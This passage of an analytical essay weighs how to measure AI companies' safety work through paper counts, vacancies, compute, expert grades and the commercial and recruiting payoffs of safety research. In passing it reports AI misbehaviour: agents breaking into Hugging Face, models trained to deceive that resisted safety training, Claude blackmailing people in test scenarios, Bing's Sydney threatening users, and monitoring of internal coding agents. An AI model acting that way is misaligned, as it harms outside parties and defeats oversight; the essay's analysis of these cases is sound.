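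OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell. The author called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. A title is weak evidence, and the cut-off at one half makes the count even less reliable. A paper on getting models to follow instructions might score 55 per cent and count in full, while a very similar one at 45 per cent would not count at all. The author also warns that the units differ between companies. Google DeepMind lists papers, while the other two choose what to put on a company blog, and OpenAI seems to choose more strictly than Anthropic. The author thinks Google DeepMind's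 share is probably the closest of the three to how its researchers spend their time.

Anthropic's safety share could also have fallen without any cut in safety research. Suppose a company publishes ten safety posts a year, and its other posts increase from five to twenty as it releases more products. Its safety share drops from 67 per cent to 33 per cent. The author accepts that something like this may have happened, because the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now have more to announce.

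A separate collection of papers supports that explanation. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card on nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It counts technical publications that could plausibly help prevent severe harm, but not research on capabilities, papers on hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) or the documents that companies publish with each new model.

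| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Anthropic published 20 safety papers in 2025, up from 7 in 2023, during the period in which the title study found the company's safety share falling. Google DeepMind published fewer safety papers each year, while its share rose slightly. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch, collected the papers up to July 2025, and the institute's staff added the later ones. Small changes in this table mean little because different collectors could easily disagree about a handful of papers. But Anthropic's increase is hard to explain that way, so its falling share is poor evidence that it was doing less safety research.

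The share may still matter to someone who believes that safety research has to keep pace with capabilities. They could look at Anthropic's twenty papers and worry that everything else was growing much faster. The number of papers is more useful for judging how much research a company has given to the rest of the field.

Both measures ignore the size of each piece of work. One paper may take two people a month, and another may take thirty people a year and thousands of chips. Both also miss work that a company keeps private. The title study mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind who report more difficulty in getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, but if true, Google DeepMind's count understates its work. Counting papers also doesn't show whether the research made the product more capable as well, which requires separate tests.

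### Counting vacancies

Companies disclose little about their staff, but their job postings are public. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that leading developers were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. The share for sales and related work had risen over the previous year from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

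The study does not report safety jobs separately, and its research figures don't measure them reliably. Those figures include people who make models more capable, and may leave out safety jobs that a company lists under engineering, security or policy. The numbers are also small. OpenAI was advertising 21 chip design jobs, which the study reports as 3 per cent of its listings, so it had roughly 700 vacancies, about 50 of them in research. One safety team's decision to expand could noticeably change those proportions.

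Vacancies also show only the staff a company wants to add. Denain and Hutcheson note that one listing may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with many openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A well-staffed safety team that nobody leaves would not appear in the listings. Outsourcing can also hide work. xAI was advertising 27 data-labelling jobs while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertised none, although, according to the study, other developers also use human labellers on a large scale. Similarly, a developer that paid outside firms to test its models would need fewer testers of its own and would look less interested in safety.

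The study is more helpful for interpreting other measures, such as safety staff as a share of all employees. If a company hires hundreds of salespeople, that share can fall even while the safety team grows. This affects Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google DeepMind, because Google's existing sales organisation sells Google DeepMind's models. The measure therefore makes Google DeepMind look better by comparison. Comparing safety staff with research and engineering staff only would be fairer, but the companies did not give Olson the workforce breakdown needed to do this.

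### Computing time

Computing time may be a better sign of a company's priorities than headcount, because it is expensive and every team wants it. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). One per cent of that is about $90 million. If each of the 119 people in Glass.ai's count cost Anthropic $1 million a year, an assumed figure, the group would cost about $60 million over those six months. A change of one percentage point in the share of computing that Anthropic gives to safety would therefore involve more money than the whole group's pay.

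People and computing power are also becoming more interchangeable. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If safety researchers work in the same way, a team of ten with plenty of computing power could run more experiments than a team of fifty without it, and a headcount would wrongly rank the larger team higher.

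Developers disclose very little about how they divide their computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, another Epoch AI study, Denain and Wu (2026) found the best evidence in documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before selling shares to the public. The documents gave total spending on computing for research and development, and Denain and Wu estimated that the final training of released models took 23 per cent of it at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was about 10 per cent. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Safety experiments would be somewhere in that remainder, but the estimates do not separate them.

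Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring more data. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, gave a total for computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the document, lists ten main findings, and none is a figure for safety staff or safety computing. One is that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company has a reason to play this down to investors and to emphasise the same costs to the public, so an unaudited estimate of safety spending could be too low in a prospectus and too high in a public statement.

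When a company promises a percentage of its computing power to safety, as OpenAI did with a fifth for its Superalignment team, the amount depends on what counts toward the total. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went into final training runs. Ten per cent of all that spending is $500 million, but ten per cent of the spending on final training runs is $50 million. A company could describe either amount as a tenth of its "training compute" if nobody had agreed on what the term covers.

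A safety team's share can also depend on whether it is measured in dollars or in calculations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs and restart failed jobs. A safety team running many small experiments would therefore account for a larger share of the company's spending than of its calculations.

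Some uses of computing are hard to classify. OpenAI runs one of its most advanced models, at its highest reasoning setting, to monitor the AI agents that write code inside the company. The model reviews the agents' conversations and actions and alerts staff to anything that seems to go against a user's intentions or company rules. This is safety work by almost any definition, and probably expensive, but it is not research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is even harder to classify, because the same training run may also teach it to be polite and write better emails.

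### Grades from experts

Because figures are lacking, the Future of Life Institute asks experts to judge companies' safety efforts. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

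Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The area closest to safety spending is "existential safety", which concerns control of AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

That area has four indicators: a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator and grade the area as a whole, so readers can't tell what grade Anthropic would have received for its support of outsiders alone. A company that funds outsiders generously but has no strategy could get the same grade as a secretive company with a good strategy. The reviewers found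 that none of the three leaders had an explicit safety strategy, and that these companies scored higher than the rest because of their research and their support for outsiders.

The evidence on outside support covers mentoring, money and access to models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all provide mentors for MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives outside researchers API credits, worth up to $1,000. The institute found no mentoring or grant programme at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the Chinese companies. Meta did give outside evaluators early access to its Muse Spark model, and the institute noted that the open models from Mistral and the Chinese companies give outsiders deep access. The evidence sheet records such help even if a company released a model's weights for commercial reasons and helped safety researchers only by accident.

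The sheet records OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project but omits Anthropic's. According to the sheet, Google DeepMind runs a research fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. This would be larger than OpenAI's gift, and recurring, but the source is a third-party directory of grants, so the fund does not belong in a total until Google confirms it.

The institute's survey contains what would be the best question in any of these studies. It asked each company to name its technical safety teams, to separate immediate product safety from long-term research, and to give the approximate number of technical FTEs in each team, counting every person once. Five of the nine companies returned the survey:

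- OpenAI named two leaders and listed eight teams and projects, including interpretability, the control of AI systems and tests for scheming, but gave no numbers.
- Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red team" groups, again without numbers. A red team attacks a company's own models to find their weaknesses.
- Meta named its teams and referred the institute to a safety report.
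- Google DeepMind returned the survey but appears to have left this question blank.
- Z.ai reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical FTEs.

Z.ai, the only company that gave a number, failed the existential safety area. Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, so the 2025 field count would probably have left it out. Lists of teams also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's list included Preparedness, its catastrophic-risk group, which it broke up a month after the institute published the index.

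A more basic weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that companies control most of the evidence. The institute says it often can't tell poor safety practices from good ones kept secret, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Some indicators also measure things other than safety work, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or supported a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. A company could employ hundreds of safety researchers and do badly on both. The grades are a reasonable guide to which companies explain themselves and let outsiders check their work, but they can't be used to work out how many people a company employs on safety or how much it spends.

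### What a usable disclosure would contain

The institute's survey question would be a good start for a company that wanted to publish real figures. The company would report FTEs by team on a fixed date, describe each team's work in a sentence, and list long-term research separately from product safeguards. It would give its research and engineering headcount for the same date, as well as its total workforce, so that a large sales department did not distort the comparison. People who split their time would count for the share they spend on safety.

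The company would report how much computing it used for safety research, in dollars and chip hours, alongside its computing totals for research and development and for the whole business. It would need to list work that serves both safety and the product separately. For example, a company might report that 3 per cent of its research computing went to projects with only a safety purpose and another 9 per cent to projects with a mixed purpose. Readers who disagree about what counts as safety work could then choose 3 per cent, 12 per cent or something in between, while working from the same figures. The company would also list grants to outsiders separately and value credits at what they cost it to provide.

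The risk of helping rivals seems a weak reason for developers to withhold these figures. A detailed breakdown by project might help a competitor, but it is hard to see how one could use the fact that 90 people work on interpretability. Anthropic has already told investors its revenue per employee and how much more code its engineers contribute than they did in 2024, both of which reveal more about how it operates. It must also have the records needed to produce the figures.

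A more serious problem is that people would start to judge companies by the figures, which would give managers a reason to rename teams, for example by calling a spam-filtering group a safety team. To guard against this, a company would have to keep the same definitions from year to year and recalculate earlier figures whenever it reorganised. An outside auditor with access to payroll and computing records could check a sample of the people and projects in each category and report how many the company had misclassified.

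## Does safety work pay through better products and a better name?

Developers have made a great deal of money from some safety research. A technique that began as safety work made chatbots useful, and customers will pay for models that are accurate and hard to misuse. Research on dangers that customers have not yet encountered is much harder to explain as a commercial investment. There is also little evidence that customers or investors pay more because a developer is careful.

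Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. A language model at first learns only to predict how a text continues, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a quiz. To correct this, a developer asks people to compare the model's answers and choose the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), the largest benefit of such methods is that they make systems much more helpful. The same training also makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or advise them on crimes, so the developer gets fewer scandals as well as a better product.

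Research on robustness (steady performance on unusual or hostile inputs) also lets developers sell to hospitals and carmakers, which need systems that keep working in unfamiliar conditions. The same research makes it harder for users to trick a model into explaining how to build a weapon. A visible failure can harm its developer, as Microsoft learned when its newly launched Bing chatbot took on a second personality called Sydney and threatened users.

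Safety failures can also bring lawsuits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes suits against Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a legal advocacy group sued the company and California's attorney general served it with a subpoena, as thezvi reported. Preventing such an incident saves a developer legal costs only if the victims could have traced the harm to that developer. When several companies' systems cause damage together, as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash", it may be unclear whom to sue.

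Some dangerous features are popular. Users may keep coming back to a model that flatters them or a chatbot that plays a devoted lover. Strauss and colleagues point out that Meta began allowing explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots even after the lawsuits against Character.ai. A developer that wants a better product therefore has good reason to fix faults that annoy customers, but much less reason to fix faults they enjoy.

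### What the companies' papers are about

If safety research were only product development, companies would mostly study topics that improve their products. Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted these into 11 topics, two of which contained no papers. For each topic, they judged whether the work would help a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its systems more useful. The table gives their judgement on usefulness and their forecast of the companies' future interest.

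| Topic | Papers | Would it make products more useful? | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Yes, greatly | Stays popular |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, by showing how models work | Stays popular |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes, in high-stakes uses | Stays popular |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Slightly | Stays popular |
| Power-seeking by models | 3 | No, and it might limit them | Grows if models start doing it |
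| Honesty | 3 | Yes | Grows if the research goes well |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 | No | Stays neglected |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | No, beyond allowing wider use | Grows |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Hardly | Stays neglected |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Yes, as agents spread | Stays neglected |
| Control of models that may be untrustworthy | 0 | No, beyond allowing wider use | Grows if outsiders show that it works |

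The most useful topic has the most papers, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the parts of it closest to a product, rather than on more speculative parts such as debate, in which two models criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. But usefulness doesn't explain the whole table. Honest models would be very valuable to customers, but the companies had published only three papers on them.

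A company that finds a way to make its model both safer and better has a commercial reason to keep the method secret from its rivals. The most profitable safety topics could therefore be the most underrepresented in published papers, and counting papers would then understate how much companies fund safety work to improve their products.

Some of the forecasts have come true since 2024. Control had been one of the two empty topics, but by 2026 OpenAI listed it among its safety teams and projects. Safety by design still looks neglected. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracked the topics of safety papers across the field from 2020 to 2025. Agent foundations, a theoretical branch of safety by design that involves defining ideas such as agency exactly, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent of the papers. Work on attacking models, defending them and restricting their abilities rose from 18 to 60 per cent as chatbots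 spread.

Commercial demand would produce such a shift, but the figures cover universities as well as companies, and academics also like to study widely used systems. The starting figures, for 2020, are also unreliable. *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and its 2020 percentages are consistent with a total of 34, six of them on agent foundations.

The forecast for multi-agent safety has been less accurate. Delaney and colleagues expected the difficulty of assigning blame to hold companies back from this research, though they noted that Google DeepMind already did related work. In June 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. The growing use of AI agents may have mattered more than the difficulty of assigning blame, since a company that sells agents needs them to deal safely with other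 companies' agents.

### Why so few papers on hallucinations and medicine?

Strauss and colleagues covered a wider range of research and reached a less flattering conclusion. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as work on safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, on topics such as medical settings, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and hallucinations. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity).

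The detailed figures make this weaker evidence against the product motive than it first appears, even though hospitals and banks pay for AI and care about its mistakes. Strauss and colleagues counted 24 company papers and 28 university papers on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, after adjusting for the share of each paper's authors who worked at each institution. Universities wrote more than twice as many papers overall, so accuracy was the subject of about 1.6 per cent of company papers and 0.8 per cent of academic ones. Medicine was the subject of about 0.6 per cent of company papers and 1.5 per cent of academic ones. Compared with universities, companies paid more attention to a fault that affects nearly every customer and less to one industry's problems.

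These are small numbers from a keyword search, which would miss a paper that called the same problem "factuality". The data also overlap with the earlier study's, because Strauss and colleagues took some of their data from Delaney and colleagues. More importantly, a company can work hard on a problem without publishing anything. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, yet large chatbot companies run filters every day. A firm has strong reasons to reduce its chatbot's medical errors but little reason to publish how often they happen, since plaintiffs could use the figures against it. The 4 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that companies ignore these risks, though it is good evidence that the public learns too little about them.

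### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also market an ordinary improvement as a safety improvement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen by checking whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

To get a single measure of capability, they first took the scores of dozens of models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. For the chat models, this combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation. A model's capability score is the sum of its test scores, each multiplied by its weight in that combination.

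Next they compared the ranking of models by capability with the ranking by each safety test, using Spearman's correlation. For *n* models without ties it is

1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models come first, second, third and fourth in capability, and the last two swap places in safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. Identical rankings give 100 per cent and reversed rankings give −100 per cent.

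Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The table shows some of the results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
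| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts people wrote to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

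Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues list public relations among the causes of safetywashing, along with researchers' desire for grants and the habit of counting whatever a safety team does as safety work. Their industry example is Google DeepMind, which reported results on a set of bias questions as a safety measure, although the people who wrote the questions meant them only as a comparison. This was a misleading use of the test, though the example doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead.

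The correlations are weaker evidence of the research's value. A model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in a hospital, even if it improved only because it got bigger. Correlation across models also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of safety training, because richer developers can afford more of both. The results do show which problems ordinary commercial progress is unlikely to solve, such as flattery and dangerous knowledge, which were worse in the more capable models of 2024.

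The same research group later built a test for one of the gaps. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Larger models were more accurate, which is the quality customers can most easily check, but they were no more honest.

The relationship can also change as models change. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applied a similar method to tests of AI agents. One measure of misaligned behaviour had a correlation of −0.45 with capability among the first 21 models and about 0.07 among 19 newer ones. The confidence interval for the change included zero, so the change could be due to chance. Still, a correlation from 2024 may not hold for 2026 models.

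### Research without a customer

Anthropic pioneered research on model organisms, even though it is the hardest topic to explain commercially. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators trained models to deceive and found that standard safety training generally failed to remove the deception. Delaney and colleagues doubted that such work would improve a product, and thought it could frighten the public and encourage regulation. It could also create legal risk, because a court may find a company negligent if it knew of a danger and sold the product anyway.

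Interpretability is a less extreme case, but the companies' interest in it was still very uneven. Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found. The three companies sell similar products to similar customers, so their research should look more alike if customer demand alone determined it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain the difference. The researchers had deliberately left values out of their analysis because it was unclear which topics a company worried about safety would choose.

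A company might still expect a distant return from safety research. If models start to seek power or deceive their operators, research that no customer pays for today will become essential to the product, and the developer that started early will have an advantage. The Hugging Face break-in made that less speculative, because a developer whose agents attack other businesses has a commercial problem. Good researchers may also choose an employer that lets them work on such questions. And the research can be cheap. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, which funds complexity theory among other things, equaled about three hours of its revenue. At that price, even a small chance of a useful result, or a modest amount of concern, would justify the gift.

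Concern about safety is most plausible as a motive when a company publishes research that could hurt it and that competitors don't do. Anthropic's deception experiments fit that description better than its work on human feedback does. They don't prove that concern was the motive, because a company might accept bad headlines to become known for safety.

### Would the companies have paid anyway?

If safety work does pay, a donor who funds it may be saving a developer money. Suppose *S* million dollars of safety work is worth 20√*S* million dollars to a company, no matter who pays for it. The figures are invented, but it is realistic that each extra million helps less than the one before. The next million is worth 10/√*S* million, and the company keeps spending until that falls to one million, which happens when *S* = 100.

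If a company wants $100 million of safety work in total and a charity pays for $30 million of it, the company will spend only $70 million. The charity saves the company $30 million and buys no additional safety. The charity would have to spend more than $100 million to raise the total. People who make this argument conclude that donors should avoid work that a developer would probably do within a few months, and instead fund political campaigns or research with little commercial value. Delaney and colleagues gave similar advice, naming model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as topics that might progress slowly without outside money.

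Outside safety research often leads a company to do more of its own, although the calculation assumes that it can replace the company's work. In 2024 the three developers had no papers on control, and Delaney and colleagues predicted that they would take it up if outsiders showed its promise. Outside research of that kind makes each additional dollar the company spends on safety more valuable, so the company spends more. Published results also reach developers that would have spent nothing on the research themselves. And where outside work does replace a company's own, leaders who care about the danger may put the savings into other safety work.

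A second version of the argument is that visible accidents serve as warnings, making companies, voters and governments more willing to pay for safety. Outside work that prevents small accidents may therefore delay the response to large ones, and the long-run level of safety might hardly change. The months after the Hugging Face break-in fit this account, since senators held hearings and developers faced stronger pressure to invest in security.

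But acting on this argument is dangerous. Nobody can guarantee that an accident will stay small, that governments will learn the right lesson from it, or that a system capable of a serious attack will show warning signs first. Even the argument's supporters expect it to fail once AI systems could take control from people, because people might not recover from the first large accident. A simpler version of the argument is more useful. Before paying for a project, a donor should ask whether a developer would have done it anyway, and how soon.

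### Do buyers reward a careful developer?

Customers have a selfish reason to care whether a model leaks their data, invents facts or obeys a hacker's instructions. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe. If one developer's extra precautions reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in ten thousand, they are worth $100 million to the world. A business that would bear a millionth of the damage gains only $100, too little to make it change supplier. Surveys of business buyers therefore need careful reading, since a manager who ranks "safety" highly may be thinking of data protection.

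In polling by David Shor that thezvi quoted in the autumn of 2026, 64 per cent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a sharp rise. People can fear AI and still choose a chatbot for how well it works.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 came closer to testing how customers behave. The company refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while OpenAI agreed to supply the military. Some ChatGPT users said they were leaving, and Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart.

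This suggests that a principled stand can attract users, at least for a while. But a download chart doesn't measure how many of them stayed or paid, and many were reacting to surveillance and weapons rather than to a safety team's work. Anthropic also lost government business over the same stand. We can't tell from the dispute whether a reputation for restraint attracts more business than it loses over several years.

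Investors have shown little sign of punishing safety failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI still raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The company might have been valued higher without the scandal, and investors may have thought its response adequate, but they did not regard the incident as ruinous. Investors may even see safety spending as a risk to profits, which would explain why, in its prospectus, Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, played down its willingness to bear such costs.

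Developers appear to be disclosing less as the market grows, though they would probably disclose more if buyers rewarded openness about safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how researchers report AI capabilities, cites a fall in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index from 58 to 40 over the index's past two editions. The index covers much more than safety, so the fall is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that developers have not lost much business by being secretive.

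This evidence supports a narrow reputational motive for safety work. A developer has good reason to avoid a failure that customers will see and connect with its name, as happened to Microsoft with Sydney. On this evidence, it has much less reason to expect extra sales from research on dangers that would affect everyone, not just its customers.

### Is talk of danger marketing?

Some critics think that developers benefit from frightening people. An executive who warns that AI could end civilisation is also telling customers and investors that his product is extraordinarily powerful. On this view, safety research is part of the advertising, because studying how to contain a model implies that it is powerful enough to need containing.

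Zvi Mowshowitz replies that companies discourage their own staff from talking about existential risk. His example is a set of interviews on the subject by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Most people who give such interviews have already left their companies. Current employees keep quiet mainly because of cultural pressure, he says, and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. If companies wanted to spread the message, he argues, they would not silence the people best able to deliver it, and the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign first. He also mentions Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. O'Callahan's team there was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

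The reply is convincing against the idea that alarm among AI researchers is a sales campaign, since people who give up a well-paid job to issue a warning are unlikely to be marketing the company. It is weaker against the suspicion that executives use the danger selectively. A company that profited from talk of danger would still want a few practised speakers to control the message, not hundreds of engineers describing its weaknesses in public, so it would have an ordinary reason to keep quiet about staff fears. Mowshowitz's evidence also comes from the people who chose to speak, so it can't show how common pressure to stay quiet is.

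A drawback of warnings as advertising is that they can put people off the product. Another poll that Mowshowitz quoted found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and he expected a much stronger reaction once voters followed the subject more closely. Anthropic met the same problem on a smaller scale when it published tests in which Claude blackmailed people in invented scenarios. Many news articles treated the behaviour as a defect of Claude. A competitor that ran the same tests without publishing the results would have avoided those headlines.

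## Do safety teams help a developer recruit, keep staff and win standing among researchers?

Bad headlines about blackmail tests may put off customers but attract researchers, who can see that Anthropic lets its staff publish awkward results. Good AI researchers are scarce and expensive. If enough of them prefer an employer with a serious safety team, the team could pay for itself through hiring, even if no product used its research. Experiments with other workers suggest that people will accept less pay from an employer they think well of. There is less evidence about AI researchers, and it consists mostly of resignations, letters and one candid email.

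### How much pay will people give up?

A compensating differential is the extra pay a worker requires to accept something unattractive about a job, or the pay a worker gives up for something attractive. Suppose a researcher has an offer of $1 million a year from a company without a safety team and would accept $900,000 from a company with one. The differential is $100,000. A developer that employs 200 researchers like her saves $20 million a year, so a safety team costing $15 million a year would more than pay for itself. If only 50 of the 200 share her preference, the developer saves at most $5 million. If it pays everyone the same, it saves nothing, because it has to offer $1 million to attract the other 150.

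Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether workers make this trade when real money is involved. She posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for a few cents, and offered a one-minute job interpreting an image. Some workers first read that the company gave to charity. Every worker then marked which payments between nothing and 30 cents they would accept. A computer picked the payment at random, and only people who had accepted that amount could do the job, so nobody gained by overstating the pay they required.

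Among 434 workers, those who had read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average and the rest asked for 15.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in twenty. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Among workers who had not read about the charity, those with perfect ratings asked for about 7 cents more than the others, and reading about the charity removed about 6 cents of that premium.

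In Burbano's second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, a site for freelancers. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, against $131 for the others. There were only 79 bids, and the gap shrank to about $30 when she left out the most extreme ones and allowed for differences between the applicants. Applicants bid less even though the message described only what the start-up hoped to do. An AI developer might also be able to hire for less by talking about safety, at least until its staff found out that it was doing little.

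Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for a job. They set up a data-entry company, advertised in 12 American cities and emailed details to more than 1,100 people who replied. The emails offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and some included four extra sentences explaining that the company worked for charities at cost. The table gives the share of people who then applied.

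| Hourly wage | Ordinary email | Email mentioning charitable work |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Overall, the four-sentence charity message raised applications by about 24 per cent, and the extra $4 raised them by about 32 per cent. The company hired 170 of the applicants and recorded their work. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that people recruited with the charity message took 15 per cent less time on each task and were slightly more accurate. They calculate that a company with at least 411 such workers would profit from spending $1 million a year on social responsibility.

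The result on quality should matter more to a frontier developer than a saving on wages. Anthropic spends billions of dollars on computing, so it gains far more from a researcher who makes better use of the chips than from a 10 per cent discount on her salary. But the estimate comes from a statistical model of 170 people describing street photographs, so the percentages are unlikely to be the same in a research laboratory.

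The biologists in Stern (2004), *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, have more in common with AI researchers. Stern surveyed people with doctorates who were looking for jobs in 1998 and 1999, and compared the offers each person had received. Among offers to the same person, the jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. Comparing different scientists can hide this difference, because the best ones tend to get offers that combine high pay with scientific freedom.

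Stern's earlier working paper put the pay discount at about 25 per cent at companies that let their scientists publish. He had data on 166 job offers to 66 people, and 123 of the offers had complete enough information on pay and conditions. The estimate is fragile because more than nine in ten offers allowed publication, which leaves only a dozen or so that did not for comparison.

Scientists also differ a great deal in how much they value publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) used data on more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who believed they were highly able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing. They also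 wanted higher salaries even when the job allowed it. By analogy, a developer may need a good safety team to recruit the best researchers, but it shouldn't expect the team to make them cheap to hire.

Burbano's percentages are a poor guide to pay in AI. Workers' answers to her follow-up questions suggest that they responded mainly because they took the charity programme as a sign that they could trust the employer, a stranger offering 14 cents who could easily cheat them. A researcher with a million-dollar offer can ask former employees what the company is like, but may still care whether it can be trusted to keep other promises, such as how much computing power the researcher's team will get.

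Stern's results carry over better, but his biologists were giving up money to publish. Safety researchers at developers can often publish too, so those who accept less pay may be doing it for the papers rather than the safety work. A researcher earning $1 million can also spare $100,000 more easily than a biologist earning $60,000 could spare $6,000, so AI researchers might give up a larger share of their pay. But a developer can pay less only while its safety team is unusual. Once several rivals have good teams and are bidding for the same researcher, she can join one without taking a pay cut.

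### What the companies reveal about their own recruiting

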